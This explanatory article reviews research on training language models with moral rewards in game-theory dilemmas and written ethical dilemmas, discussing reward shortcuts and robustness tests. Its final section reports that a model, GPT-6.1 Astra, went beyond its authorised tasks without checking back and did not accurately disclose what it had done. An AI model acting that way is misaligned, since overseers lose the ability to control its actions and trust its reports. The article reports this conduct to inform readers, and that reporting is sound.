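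The two purely moral rewards are easier to satisfy. An agent that always cooperates never gets the duty penalty. It also gets the highest utilitarian reward available in every round, since cooperating raises the total from 4 to 6 if the opponent cooperates and from 2 to 4 if the opponent defects. So a model could earn the maximum by always giving the same answer, without using the points or the opponent's last move.

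### Training on two words

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. When the model plays a game, these probabilities are its policy. The prompt contained the payoff table, both players' previous moves and an instruction to answer "action1" (cooperate) or "action2" (defect). It did not name the game, to make the model less likely to repeat what its training data said about the prisoner's dilemma.

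After each answer, a program calculated the reward, which was −6 for anything other than the two permitted answers. PPO, the algorithm that also trained the Craftax agents, then made answers more likely if their rewards were higher than expected. A further penalty kept the model's probabilities close to their original values so that it could still write coherent text.

Tennant and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 for 1,000 episodes of five rounds each against *tit-for-tat*, a fixed strategy that copies the other player's previous move. In other runs, two learning models played each other. The researchers repeated each experiment five times.

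The prompt also included a question about which action would achieve "the highest possible score in points". The moral rewards therefore trained the model to give answers that did not fit this question, at least for a single round of the game.

### Cooperation and its cost

The selfish model learned to defect. The duty-based model stopped defecting against cooperators almost entirely, and it came to prefer cooperation in general, although its reward did not depend on how it treated a defector. The utilitarian model learned to cooperate. With the combined reward, the model cooperated about half the time and rarely defected against a cooperator. When two models learned together, the utilitarian and combined rewards led to slightly more defection.

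Complying with the moral value did not lose the model any points against tit-for-tat. Mutual cooperation earns 3 points per round, while the selfish model's mutual defection earns 1. A selfish player would also cooperate if it valued the next round at more than a third of the current one, because defecting once gains 1 point now and loses 3 in the next round if the player then returns to cooperation. The training probably rewarded each answer only for its own round, so the selfish model was not trained to take later rounds into account. Against an opponent that plays at random, always cooperating earns an average of 1.5 points per round and always defecting earns 2.5, so compliance lowers the average score by 1 point per round.

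Tennant and colleagues also trained models on the selfish reward for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward for another 500. These models became more cooperative, but less so than those trained on a moral reward from the start. The paper is inconsistent about how they behaved afterwards. One passage describes them as playing much like the purely moral models, while another reports that they fell further short of both moral standards. It is therefore unclear how much of the selfish strategy remained.

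### Four other games

The researchers then tested the models against a random opponent in the original game and four others, using the new action names "action3" and "action4". The duty-based model almost never defected against a cooperator in any game, and it mostly defected against opponents who had just defected, so it was responding to the opponent's last move. The utilitarian model almost always cooperated in every game.

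Cooperating usually raises the players' combined points, so most of these games cannot show whether the model was aiming for a higher total. The averages below are calculated from the payoff tables for an opponent that picks each action half the time.

| Game | Combined points if the agent always cooperates | Combined points if it always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 5.5 | 2.5 |
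| Chicken | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective Coordination | 1 | 4 |

Defective Coordination is the only game that shows whether a model has learned the moral value or just a habit of cooperating. Each player gets 4 points if both defect and 1 if both cooperate. The utilitarian model kept cooperating, so it had not learned to maximise the combined points. Tennant and colleagues suggest that training on the prisoner's dilemma had biased it towards cooperation.

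The duty-based model's good score in Defective Coordination is also doubtful evidence of a moral value. Both players gain most in this game by defecting together, so "cooperate" is only a label and defecting against a cooperator is not a betrayal.

### A moral value or a habit?

The models chose much as before when the researchers described the payoffs in sentences instead of a table. When the researchers described two flatmates deciding whether to clean, without any points, the choices moved closer to random, though the moral models still leaned towards cooperation.

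Swapping the meanings of the two training names was more damaging. "Action2" now meant cooperating, but the models still used the names as they had in training, so the selfish model looked very moral and the morally trained models looked worse. A model that copied its opponent's last move would have passed this test, so the duty-based model seems to have tied its norm partly to particular words.

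Reversing both the rows and the columns of the payoff table had a similar effect, making the selfish model more cooperative than the moral ones. Reversing only the rows or only the columns made little difference, so the models were not simply choosing the lower row.

The models also tended to answer with one of the action names when a prompt mentioned a game but no payoffs. The duty-based model usually chose "action3". Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that it may have learned to pick the lower-numbered action.

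The results suggest that the duty-based model learned a rule that depends on the opponent's behaviour but is partly tied to the game's format, while the utilitarian model learned little more than to cooperate. Researchers could test the models better by changing names, order and phrasing without changing the moral situation, which should leave the model's choice the same. They could then keep the wording and change only the morally relevant payoffs, which should change the choice. Training on Defective Coordination alongside the prisoner's dilemma, with shuffled names, would stop a model from earning the full utilitarian reward with one fixed answer.

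A harder test would describe the dilemma in ordinary moral language. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) places models in prisoner's dilemmas with an explicit moral context and finds that they often fail to act morally when doing so conflicts with their own interests. Those models had not been trained with moral rewards, so testing models that had been on the same scenarios would show whether the training helps outside matrix games.

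Even a model that had fully learned the utilitarian value would be easy to exploit. If its opponent always defects, cooperating gives the two players a total of 4 and defecting gives 2, so the model should keep cooperating and earn nothing. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) used a different method, Advantage Alignment, to train 7-billion-parameter models that cooperated with cooperators and defected against an opponent that always defected. This is closer to the duty-based norm, which allows retaliation.

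### Models that already cooperate

Moral rewards may have little to correct in larger models. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Arth Singh (2026) applied rewards like those of Tennant and colleagues to a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model that already cooperated in more than 95% of rounds. In one experiment, the moral part of the reward applied to only 10 of 3,040 answers. However, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that recent models consistently defected in social dilemmas played only once, where the opponent cannot retaliate.

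Moral training nevertheless changed the 27-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on 200 questions about everyday right and wrong fell from 78% to 66.5%, while a model trained on the selfish reward scored 77.5%. A 9-billion-parameter model improved slightly, so moral training does not always lower accuracy. On separate narrative dilemmas, the larger morally trained model kept to ethical choices much better when instructions in the prompt pushed it to abandon them.

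Models trained with a random reward did not improve in this way, so training alone is unlikely to have caused the improvement. But the random reward came with every answer, while the moral reward came very rarely, so Singh cannot rule out that some other rare reward would have worked as well.

### Moral theories and unseen dilemmas

An and Du (2025), in *MoralReason*, object that the training and test games of Tennant and colleagues are too similar to show that a model has generalised a moral value. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025) trained GPT-4o to imitate the choices that a selfish or a moral player would make in a prisoner's dilemma, and An and Du raise a related objection to this work. An and Du instead used written dilemmas, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother die.

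The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, for each of three moral theories: utilitarianism, deontology (duty-based ethics) and virtue ethics. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, had labelled the option that each theory favours. During training, the model generated four answers to each dilemma, and the training algorithm, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), made the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

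An answer earned 3 points for choosing the option the theory favours, lost 1 for choosing the other, and lost 3 if the choice was unclear. It also earned 0.3 points for each of the theory's keywords in its reasoning, up to 2 points. A wrong choice could therefore earn at most 1 point, less than the 3 points for a right choice with no keywords.

The researchers trained on 119 dilemmas on which the theories disagree and tested on 50 others:

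| Theory | Score before training | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontology | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 |

The utilitarian model improved throughout training. The duty-based model peaked halfway through and then got worse, and the virtue model never improved. An and Du attribute the virtue model's lack of improvement to the original model's preference for virtue ethics. That does not explain much, since a score of 0.586 left plenty of room for improvement.

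To score a model, An and Du calculate how often it agrees with each theory, divide these shares by a constant τ and apply softmax, which exaggerates differences when τ is small. A score of 0.964 therefore does not mean that the model chose the utilitarian option 96% of the time. With τ = 0.1, for example, a model would get that score by agreeing with utilitarianism in 70% of the dilemmas, deontology in 28% and virtue ethics in 32%. An and Du also selected each model's best score on the test dilemmas, which favours points in training when the model happened to do well.

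Here too, a habit of picking the second option more often could explain part of the gain. In the dataset, deontology favours the first option in 75% of dilemmas and utilitarianism in 59%. The gap should be wider among the dilemmas on which the theories disagree, so this habit alone would make a model seem more utilitarian. Reversing the order of the options would test this.

### Consistent answers

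De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) made that check on a small Gemma 4 model in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They rewarded the model for the quality of its arguments, whichever verdict it reached. It argued 156 dilemmas from classic novels, using the viewpoints of five ethical theories. For each dilemma and theory, the model wrote eight answers and then judged its own answers against one another.

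Reversing the order of the options changed the original model's verdict on 14.3% of the 680 ambiguous dilemmas from which An and Du built their dataset, and the trained model's verdict on 6.6%. But the trained model sided with the narrator almost as often as the original did (44.0% versus 45.3%), and its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable was lower (53.4% versus 56.5%). Passing a reordering test is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because a model's answers can become more stable without getting better.

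Putting four chosen examples in the prompt, without training, reduced changed verdicts to 2.1% and siding with the narrator to 26.8%. However, the model then accepted the user's framing in 29% of advice posts, up from 5.2%.

Later training may also weaken a moral value. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) found that training for helpfulness weakened a model's previously trained compassion. Reinforcement learning weakened it more than supervised training did, despite using less than a third as much data. Developers should repeat a model's moral tests after each new round of training.

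### Staying within authority

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making a model persist with difficult tasks and keeping it from unauthorised actions. A Reuters report relayed in Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* adds that OpenAI confirmed the decision and gave no new release date. The case concerns limits on a model's authority and is not evidence for or against the moral rewards tested in these games and dilemmas.
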